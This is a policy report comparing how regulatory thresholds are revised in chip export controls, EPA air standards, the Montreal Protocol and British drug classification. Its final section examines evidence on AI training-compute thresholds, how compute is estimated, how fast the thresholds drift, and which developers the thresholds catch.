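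The higher limits may still have been right. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many of them would have needed a licence for sale to a civilian buyer in Russia. Tracking every desktop computer in the world would have been impractical whatever a threat assessment found. But a better assessment could have shown Congress whether 190,000 MTOPS was too high, too low or about right, which the evidence on availability alone couldn't do. Congress kept the notice rules anyway, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing them.

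### A new way of measuring speed

Critics of MTOPS objected to the unit as well as the limits. Two machines with the same rating can differ greatly in usefulness, because one may have too little memory for a large simulation, or its processors may exchange data too slowly to work together on one problem. Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that these weaknesses in the measure might be serious enough for the government to reconsider it.

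By January 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the United States and other countries coordinate export controls, had adopted a measure based on teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. The Commerce Department put it into American rules that April under the name Adjusted Peak Performance, replacing the limit of 190,000 MTOPS with one of 0.75 "weighted teraflops".

The new measure counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulations typically use, and multiplies each processor's speed by a weight. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, get a weight of 0.9, and all others get 0.3. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a machine built from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraflops and a vector machine at about 0.83. The measure was a better proxy for scientific computing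 than MTOPS, but it still measured theoretical peak speed. Its limit also went out of date, and the government has raised it several times since.

### From supercomputers to AI chips

Adjusted Peak Performance is a poor proxy for usefulness in AI because it doesn't count operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which make up most of an AI chip's work. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it instead multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

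Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia had announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The company later did the same with its newer H100, selling a version called the H800.

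In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange and kept the limit of 4,800, now expressed as "total processing performance". This put the A800 over the limit, though the chip itself had not changed. The department also added a measure of performance density, which divides a chip's performance by its area. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips that together did the work of one large one.

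The supercomputer limits had become obsolete as computers became faster and more widespread. The first chip limit failed because Nvidia knew the exact threshold and designed a product to fall below it. The department could see the problem from Nvidia's catalogue without studying military uses, so it could revise the limit quickly. But this evidence did not establish how much computing power China's armed forces needed.

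Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules with the H20. The rules covered data-centre chips of its size that scored 2,400 or more, and the H20 scored 2,368. It was much slower than the H100 at calculation but had very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model for users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, even though the chip was under every published limit. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

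The Commerce Department changed its policy again in January 2026. It had generally presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips above the 2023 limits to China, but the new rule provides for case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a processing performance of about 15,800, falls within both limits. Exporters must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before shipment. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is below 21,000, but the rule gives neither it nor any other outside body a role in assessing whether that limit is right.

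## Advisers on air quality, ozone and drug classes: when advice changed the rule

Unlike the limits on chip exports, American limits on air pollution are set with formal advice from outside experts. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to create a committee of scientists that advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency can reject the advice but has to explain why. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten a limit after expert panels report, without each country ratifying the change. In Britain, ministers must consult a council of experts before they move a drug to another legal class, but they can then do the opposite of what it recommends.

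### The five-year review of air standards

The EPA Administrator sets national standards for six common pollutants. Where pollution exceeds a standard, the state has to reduce emissions. The Clean Air Act requires the Administrator to pick the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Administrator may not consider cost when choosing that level. The EPA can consider how hard a standard is to meet only when enforcing it.

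The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to air quality standards, described the review process in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Every five years, the EPA Administrator must complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards, and revise the standards if appropriate. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee does its own review and should report about a year before the Administrator's deadline. If the EPA's rule differs from the committee's advice in any important respect, the agency must publish its reasons, which opponents can challenge in court.

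Congress added the five-year review cycle as a last-minute detail, according to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010). The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. The deadline has therefore served mainly to let people sue the agency when it fails to act.

The reviews have changed what the EPA measures as well as the limits it sets. The agency first regulated soot by the total weight of particles in the air. When studies linked illness more closely to small particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a standard for those under 2.5. These were better proxies for harm than total weight. Congress also paid for ten years of research on particles, timed to inform the next reviews.

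### Ozone in 2008: advice the EPA explained away

Ground-level ozone irritates the lungs. In October 2006 the committee unanimously told the EPA that there was no scientific justification for keeping the ozone standard at 0.08 parts per million, and recommended a standard between 0.060 and 0.070. The agency chose 0.075 in March 2008.

The D.C. Circuit's *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) describes the disputed evidence, which included two small experiments by William Adams. In each, thirty volunteers breathed ozone at various concentrations, including 0.08 and 0.06 parts per million but nothing in between. At 0.06, no more than six lost at least a tenth of their lung function, a loss the EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. The agency reanalysed the later study and found the average loss at 0.06 statistically significant, although Adams disagreed. It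 then decided that thirty people were too few to represent the country. Some of the committee's scientists also had doubts, and one called the number of data points "pitiful".

States and health groups sued because they thought the EPA's ozone limit of 0.075 parts per million was too weak, while Mississippi and several industry groups thought it was too strict. The judges upheld the limit. They wrote that their job was to decide whether the EPA had been rational, not to weigh the evidence again. They accepted the agency's reasons for departing from the advice partly because the committee hadn't made clear whether its upper limit of 0.070 was a scientific finding about where harm begins or a judgment about how cautious to be. An advisory body that wants its advice to be hard to reject should therefore say which of its conclusions are scientific findings.

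The EPA did lose on a separate ozone standard meant to protect crops and other plants. The committee had recommended measuring exposure over a whole growing season. The agency agreed that this made more biological sense but set the same eight-hour standard it used for human health. The court sent the plant standard back because the EPA had never determined how much protection plants needed.

The next Administrator, Lisa Jackson, also thought 0.075 was too weak (Lazarus 2013). She began to reconsider it, but the agency dropped the effort in September 2011 at President Obama's request. The EPA adopted 0.070 in October 2015, nine years after the committee's letter.

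The committee's advice helped the EPA in court more than it helped those who wanted a stricter rule. A JD Supra article called the failure of the industry challenge unsurprising, since the committee had recommended an even lower limit. But a standard above the committee's range also survived a legal challenge, so an Administrator who rejects the advice can still win by giving a reasonable explanation.

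### Fine particles: from 12 to 9

In December 2020 the EPA kept its annual standard for particles under 2.5 micrometres, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Its advisory committee had split. Some members stressed how uncertain the link to deaths and serious illness was, while others pointed to harm in places that already met the standard.

President Biden's Administrator then dismissed the whole committee. He reappointed two of its members to the new one, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. All members of the new committee agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9 in March 2024.

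New appointments may not fully explain the new advice. One of the two returning advisers had supported 12 in the earlier review but now considered it inadequate in light of newer studies. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but it is the only direct evidence that the research mattered apart from the appointments.

The two Administrators also used different methods to derive a standard from the studies. Each study compares illness or death with pollution and reports the average concentration people breathed. In 2020 the Administrator took the mean of those averages across a group of studies, which was 13.5, and saw no need to change the standard because it was already lower. In 2024 his successor set the standard slightly below the lowest average in any key study, which was 9.3. Some of the later studies were new, including the one that reported 9.3, but the choice of method accounts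 for much of the difference. No experiment can establish whether a "margin of safety" should start from the mean of the studies' averages or from the lowest one.

Industry groups argued that the EPA's own reasoning supported a standard of 10. The agency had written that a standard up to 15–18% above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below that average, and 15% above the study average of 9.3 is 10.7. The Administrator answered that he wanted to protect people living where the air was dirtiest. Several states called the whole rule a disguised effort at "environmental justice", but the court found nothing in the record to support this and held that the Administrator could consider the health of people in those areas.

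### The standard and the committee in 2025 and 2026

On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed the committee's members by email, saying the committee was being "reset" (Michigan Public, 2025). The agency then asked the court to pause the case over the 2024 standard, saying it intended to replace the rule. In November 2025, it asked the judges to strike the rule down instead.

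Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* notes that this would have spared the agency a new rulemaking to repeal the standard. The EPA would have had to take public comment and explain why it was departing from the 2022 advice. The committee's seats were also still empty, so nobody could have given the agency different advice.

The court refused on 26 June 2026. It held that cost was still irrelevant and that the 2024 Administrator had explained his reasons well enough. It also rejected the argument that he had to repeat the full five-yearly review to revise a standard early. This may help the present EPA too. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reads the ruling as giving the agency more freedom to revisit standards early, though any weaker standard would still have to meet the act's health test.

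A trial court in California then ordered the EPA to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that violate the 2024 standard, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling.

The EPA appointed a new committee in March 2026. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) promises "rigorous, independent" advice and lists the seven members. The chair, consultant Tony Cox, also held the post during Trump's first term. Two members work for state environmental agencies, one for the steelmaker Nucor and one for Orion, which makes carbon black. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that the committee has no academic researchers, who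 usually fill most of the seats, though many were nominated.

According to Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), three administrations in a row have replaced the EPA's advisers wholesale. The firm suggests that judges may come to trust the committee less. A more immediate problem is that the duty to explain makes the committee harder to ignore but doesn't protect it from a President who replaces its members. If the new committee recommends going back to 12, an Administrator who raised the limit would be following advice, and one who wanted to keep 9 would have to justify it.

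### The ozone layer: tightening a treaty without ratifying it again

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy it, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The 50% cut was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed 95%, and European governments that wanted much less.

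The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol knew its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals might be wrong. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but no one had yet proved what caused it, so the negotiators left it out of their calculations. Instead, they required governments to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from panels of experts. Today three panels cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

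Under the treaty, adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, while tightening the limit on a chemical already covered takes only an "adjustment". Governments try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries voting. An adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. Members have never needed the vote, but a country that wants to hold out knows it can be outvoted.

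The first adjustment followed from the first assessment. Aircraft flights over Antarctica in 1987 had linked the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals. The scientific panel reported in 1989 that the air contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and that this would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, which would halve CFC use. The hole had appeared when the level was about 2, so it would not close unless CFC emissions stopped almost entirely. The technology panel reported that industry could eliminate nearly all CFC use by 2000.

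Governments met in London in June 1990 and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. This adjustment took effect in March 1991. An amendment adopted at the same meeting added other chemicals, such as the solvent methyl chloroform, but it needed twenty ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. In November 1992, governments moved the CFC phase-out up to 1996.

The adjustment procedure was only one reason for this speed. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

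Substitutes were harder to find for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. A 1997 adjustment banned most uses in industrialised countries from 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no workable alternative, and the treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses. For 2005, governments let the United States use more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The review cycle and voting rules were the same as for CFCs, so the cost of switching is a likely reason for the difference.

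### Britain's drug classes: advice that ministers could reject

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C. A drug's class works much like a numerical threshold because it determines the maximum penalty. The maximum prison sentence for possessing cannabis is five years if it is in class B and two years if it is in class C.

The act also set up the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, whose members are unpaid experts appointed by the government. Ministers must consult it before they ask Parliament to move a drug to another class. The act doesn't require them to follow the advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

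Cannabis moved from class B to C in January 2004, as the council had recommended. The government then twice asked the council to reconsider, mainly because of fears about mental illness, and both times the council advised leaving the drug in class C. Home Secretary Charles Clarke accepted that advice in 2006. A later Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, rejected it in 2008, and cannabis returned to class B in January 2009.

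The council's 2008 report had found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness. Doctors' records showed no rise in schizophrenia between 1996 and 2005. Most members concluded that cannabis was less harmful than other drugs in class B. Smith pointed to the spread of stronger varieties, which made up about 80% of police seizures, and argued that the law should err on the side of caution when the long-term harm is uncertain. The council had also considered this trend. They disagreed mostly about what to do when evidence is incomplete, which is a legitimate question for a minister. But the act did not require her to explain why the same uncertainty had justified class C two years earlier.

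David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, became the council's chair in late 2008. He soon angered Smith with an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and in February 2009 she rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy from class A to B. In a lecture that July he criticised the cannabis decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. A pamphlet based on the lecture came out in October. The next Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days, saying he couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt's defenders replied that he had given an academic lecture on his own subject. Five other members resigned over the following two weeks.

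The dismissal led to some protection for advisers. In 2010 the government published principles that recognised their academic freedom, and in 2011 the Home Office and the council agreed that a Home Secretary who intended to reject important advice would explain why to the chair. Ministers still rejected the council's advice when they banned khat, a mild stimulant leaf, in 2014 and put nitrous oxide in class C in 2023. They accepted its advice to move ketamine up from class C to B. These examples suggest that ministers find it easier to follow advice to tighten the law than advice to relax it, although they did follow advice to relax the law on cannabis in 2004.

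### How often governments plan to revise their rules

McCray and colleagues searched for American programmes that planned for revision from the start. To count, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining a rule and have a system for gathering new evidence for that review. They assembled 32 federal initiatives, mainly in health, safety and the environment, from their own inquiries and a 1996 survey by two government lawyers.

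They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that the review had happened or because it hadn't concerned the substance of the rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some others changed rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted using them.

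McCray and colleagues kept only the programmes they could confirm, which left five: air standards, aircraft safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, nutritional standards for people, and nutritional standards for animals. Their survey is less encouraging than the one for the Administrative Conference, but in that one agencies judged their own reviews and may have been generous. McCray and colleagues searched informally, however, and expected that others might find more cases.

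All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides what to do about its recommendations. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation and made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused officials of resisting its advice. The board cannot make rules, but the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations across all forms of transport. It also collects its own evidence from every crash, while the Clean Air committee and the British drugs council can't collect their own.

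McCray and colleagues found that planned revision usually came from outside the agency running the programme. Agencies worried about looking indecisive and about the burden of reopening old rules. Companies and campaigners didn't push for it either, perhaps because both feared losing what they had already won.

### Conditions across the three cases

The table compares the three systems on conditions that might explain when advice changes a rule.

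| Condition | U.S. air standards | Montreal Protocol | British drug classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | Every five years; often late, but courts can enforce it | At least every four years | None |
| Duty to respond to advice | Yes, with reasons that courts can review | Governments must reassess limits using the panels' reports, but need not give reasons | Duty to consult; since 2011, an undertaking to explain rejections |
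| Own data | No; the committee reviews published research that the EPA compiles | Little; the panels pool measurements from research groups and knowledge from industry | Little; the council relies on surveys, medical records and police seizures |
| Available substitutes or low cost of change | Varies, and the EPA may not consider cost when setting a standard | Good for most CFC uses, poor for some uses of methyl bromide | Little direct cost to reclassify a drug, but a political risk in looking lenient |
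| Organised losers | Industry and some states, opposed by health groups and other states | Few among CFC makers, who could sell substitutes; more among farmers | Few; drug users rarely lobby |
| What happened | Ozone: partly followed in 2008, fully in 2015. Fine particles: followed in 2024 | CFC cut raised from 50% to 100% within three years | Cannabis: followed in 2004, rejected in 2008 |

Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them for CFCs, so its success can't be credited to any one. It is also famous because it worked, which makes it more likely to be picked as a case. Treaties whose expert panels achieved nothing are harder to find, and they might have had the same review dates and voting rules. Adding the cocaine ratio and the computer export limits gives only five cases, all chosen because something notable happened.

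Comparisons within a single system are more informative, because the legal rules stay the same. The British council's advice on cannabis didn't change between 2006 and 2008, but a new Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, reversed the decision. The EPA kept the fine-particle standard at 12, then lowered it to 9 just over three years later under the same statute, with a new President, a new committee and new studies. The law on advice can't explain either change, since it was the same before and after. It did affect how much the government had to justify, because Smith had to satisfy Parliament, while the EPA also had to satisfy a court.

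## Evidence on AI compute thresholds: what they measure and whom they catch

The EPA's advisers could draw on decades of health studies, but research on AI compute thresholds barely existed before 2024. Much of the research relies on outsiders' estimates of what companies have done. The thresholds are based on the premise that a model that took more computation to train is more capable, and therefore more dangerous.

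### Why regulators count compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case that models trained with more compute tend to be capable of more harm. Their argument starts from scaling laws. Researchers have found that as training compute grows, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data, falls fairly regularly. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and a model that is good at a useful task such as writing software can also do more harm in the wrong hands.

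Each step in that argument is an imperfect correlation. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and abilities sometimes seem to jump when loss has barely changed. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Suppose each of the three links (compute to loss, loss to capability, capability to risk) had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk. Compute and risk would then correlate at only about 0.5.

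Compute is still attractive because it is practical. Developers can estimate it before training, so the law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold tends to spare small companies.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results would determine most of the precautions. European law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU.

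### How to estimate a model's compute

Outsiders who know a developer's hardware estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time, and the share of the rated speed achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia A100s running for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold, but at 35% they perform about 9.4 × 10^24, just below it.

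A second method uses the size of the model and of its training data. Data for language models comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameter, or six in total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

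Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same figure.

Many companies don't publish what hardware they used or how large their model is. In those cases Epoch often estimates compute from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. It plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve, and reads off how much compute a given score would normally take. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the real 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

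Sometimes the only evidence of how much compute a model used is a statement about its training cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that runs almost exactly from the European threshold to the American states' threshold.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores assume that compute tracks capability, so they can't be evidence that it does. That evidence has to come from models whose compute is known independently, and there are few of these among the most advanced models.

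### Small models that beat large ones

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Its main evidence comes from a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download. Over two years, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters beat a growing number of larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Hooker credits better training data and methods.

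Hooker compared the models by parameters, but the laws count operations. The comparison is less striking in operations because small models often train on far more text. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10^23. Llama therefore outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, though it had only about a twentieth of the parameters. This still contradicts the premise, but both models were well below 10^25 FLOP, so the result is weak evidence of how well compute sorts models near the legal thresholds.

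Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that models far below those thresholds already produce toxic text and leak memorised private data. Heim and Koessler would address privacy through rules for every general-purpose model, since a compute threshold is meant for harm on a much larger scale. Hooker's further objection that no model in use had reached 10^26 stopped being true within a year, when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025.

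Hooker ran the research arm of Cohere, which develops AI models, and some of the efficient small models in the essay are Cohere's. This doesn't make the leaderboard results wrong, and others can check them.

Both sides agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for a filter. If crossing the threshold only means notifying a regulator and running some tests, then catching a harmless model places little burden on its developer. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and the tests can't correct that mistake because the law doesn't require them for a model below the threshold.

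### How fast the thresholds drift

Researchers disagree about how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates roughly sixfold a year, partly by looking for newer models that match older ones with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

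The table shows how much compute would later match a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After three years | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
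| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | *The Closing Window*, as the top of its range |

The last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend. A single A100 at its rated speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in under two days, and nobody has reported training a model comparable to a 10^25 FLOP one with so little compute. But even the choice between threefold and sixfold changes the result by a factor of eight after three years.

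This uncertainty also makes it harder to improve the thresholds by using "effective compute", a measure Heim and Koessler discuss that adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute would be a better proxy for capability, but regulators would first have to agree on an efficiency rate, and a company could contest whatever rate they picked.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly at large scale. Frontier developers have gained a factor of tens of thousands from better algorithms, while small developers' gains have been closer to those from better hardware. If that is right, a rate measured on the largest models overstates how quickly small developers will catch up. Thresholds of 10^23 and 10^26 would then become outdated at different speeds, and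 a reviewer would need separate evidence for each. *A Rosetta Stone* can't settle this because its data cover too narrow a range of starting sizes.

Lowering the threshold to keep pace with falling compute needs works only for a while. *The Closing Window* points out that as those needs fall, developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were one day enough to train such a model, no compute threshold would be enforceable. The computer export limits of the 1990s had the same problem once fast machines became too common to track.

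### Compute that the thresholds miss

A model's capability depends on its main training run and on later adjustments such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to leave these adjustments out when measuring compute, because they usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run and companies repeat them so often that re-measuring every version would be burdensome. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that such enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

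The 1% figure may be out of date because it predates the release of "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The laws count compute more broadly. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the generation of artificial training data, and California's statute includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

No current threshold counts the compute used to run a model after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get more out of a finished model, such as having it reason step by step or write many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the user can recognise a correct solution. Twenty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, without adding to the model's training compute.

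Heim and Koessler argued that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts compute also loses capability. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, challenges this premise more directly. With distillation, the developer can keep much of the capability and may stay below the threshold, depending on whether the law counts the computation that went into the large model's outputs.

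Companies have also moved computation into research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they now run many experiments to find efficient training methods before starting a long training run. The computation used in those experiments need not count towards the final model's total. xAI's Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

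Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is more capable. It estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of mid-2025, was below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American states have adopted.

Compute still has some value as a proxy for capability. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is very likely to be more capable than one from the same year trained with 10^22. But compute is much weaker evidence of which model is more capable when the two are within a factor of ten of each other, and disputes about who is covered usually involve models close to the threshold.

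### Models and developers above the thresholds

In mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and none is a university. Seven of the developers are American, three are Chinese, one is Saudi, and one, Mistral, is from the European Union.

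Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. It has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33, including models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Huawei, and for none of the 19 models on the list from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will cross each threshold. It assumes that the world's computation for AI will grow about fourfold a year, that 40% of it will go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and that developers will divide that share among large and small models as they did in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from investment in the largest training run each year.

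| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (a count) | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | Kumar and Manning |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10–80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) | Epoch AI |

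Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's run from a pessimistic to an optimistic investment scenario. The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, but both rely on the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data. Kumar and Manning also checked their model against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside its interval. This was an easy test because they had used data from those years to build the model.

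The database covers only "notable" models, such as those that researchers cite often or that cost over a million dollars to train. It therefore misses more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. When Epoch made its forecast, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. The forecasts may also include models that the laws don't cover, since neither the EU nor an American state regulates a model that is available only in China. And if companies keep shifting computation from training runs to experiments, the forecasts will prove too high.

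In all the forecasts, a fixed threshold catches more models each year than the year before. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. They forecast that it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker similarly proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of each year's models and combining it with several other measures of risk.

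A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it stops covering models that are no less dangerous than before. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a compute estimate, only six are within a factor of ten of Grok-3's training compute, and they belong to five large American companies. Mistral and every Chinese developer would drop out unless one of the unconfirmed models qualified. A moving threshold makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, with capabilities nobody yet understands. It makes less sense if the danger is that a model can help someone make a weapon, because the model can still do that after a rival trains a bigger one.

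### Who carries the burden

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation to train a model costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They call their assumption about chip rental prices optimistic, and the figures exclude staff and experiments. Most universities and start-ups can't spend that much on one training run, so they stay below the thresholds for now. But the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so in four years the smaller run would cost less than $2 million.

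There seem to be no published figures for what compliance costs companies of different sizes, but any cost that doesn't grow with a company's size will weigh more on smaller ones. For example, a hypothetical $1 million a year to meet the European duties would be a seventh of the cost of a 10^25 training run. It would be negligible for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The American states' revenue tests reduce the burden on smaller companies, but the European threshold has no such test.

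Many of the smaller developers on Epoch's list only just exceed 10^25 FLOP. Aramco, Inflection and Huawei have no model estimated at more than 1.2 × 10^25. By Epoch's estimates, raising the European threshold to 2 × 10^25 would remove nine of the 33 models and four of the twelve developers (Aramco, Inflection, Huawei and Nvidia). Mistral would remain, with one model estimated at 2.1 × 10^25. Since Epoch's estimates for several of these models could easily be off by a factor of two, outsiders cannot tell which companies such a change would help.

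Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a disadvantage. Outsiders can usually calculate their compute from the published size of the model and its training data, whereas a closed developer near the threshold can keep its figure secret. The AI Act also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they are models with systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's open model may also become subject to the rules, though Epoch, citing discussions about how to implement the Act, expected this to happen only if the change significantly affected the model's risk. Kumar and Manning's forecasts leave these companies out.

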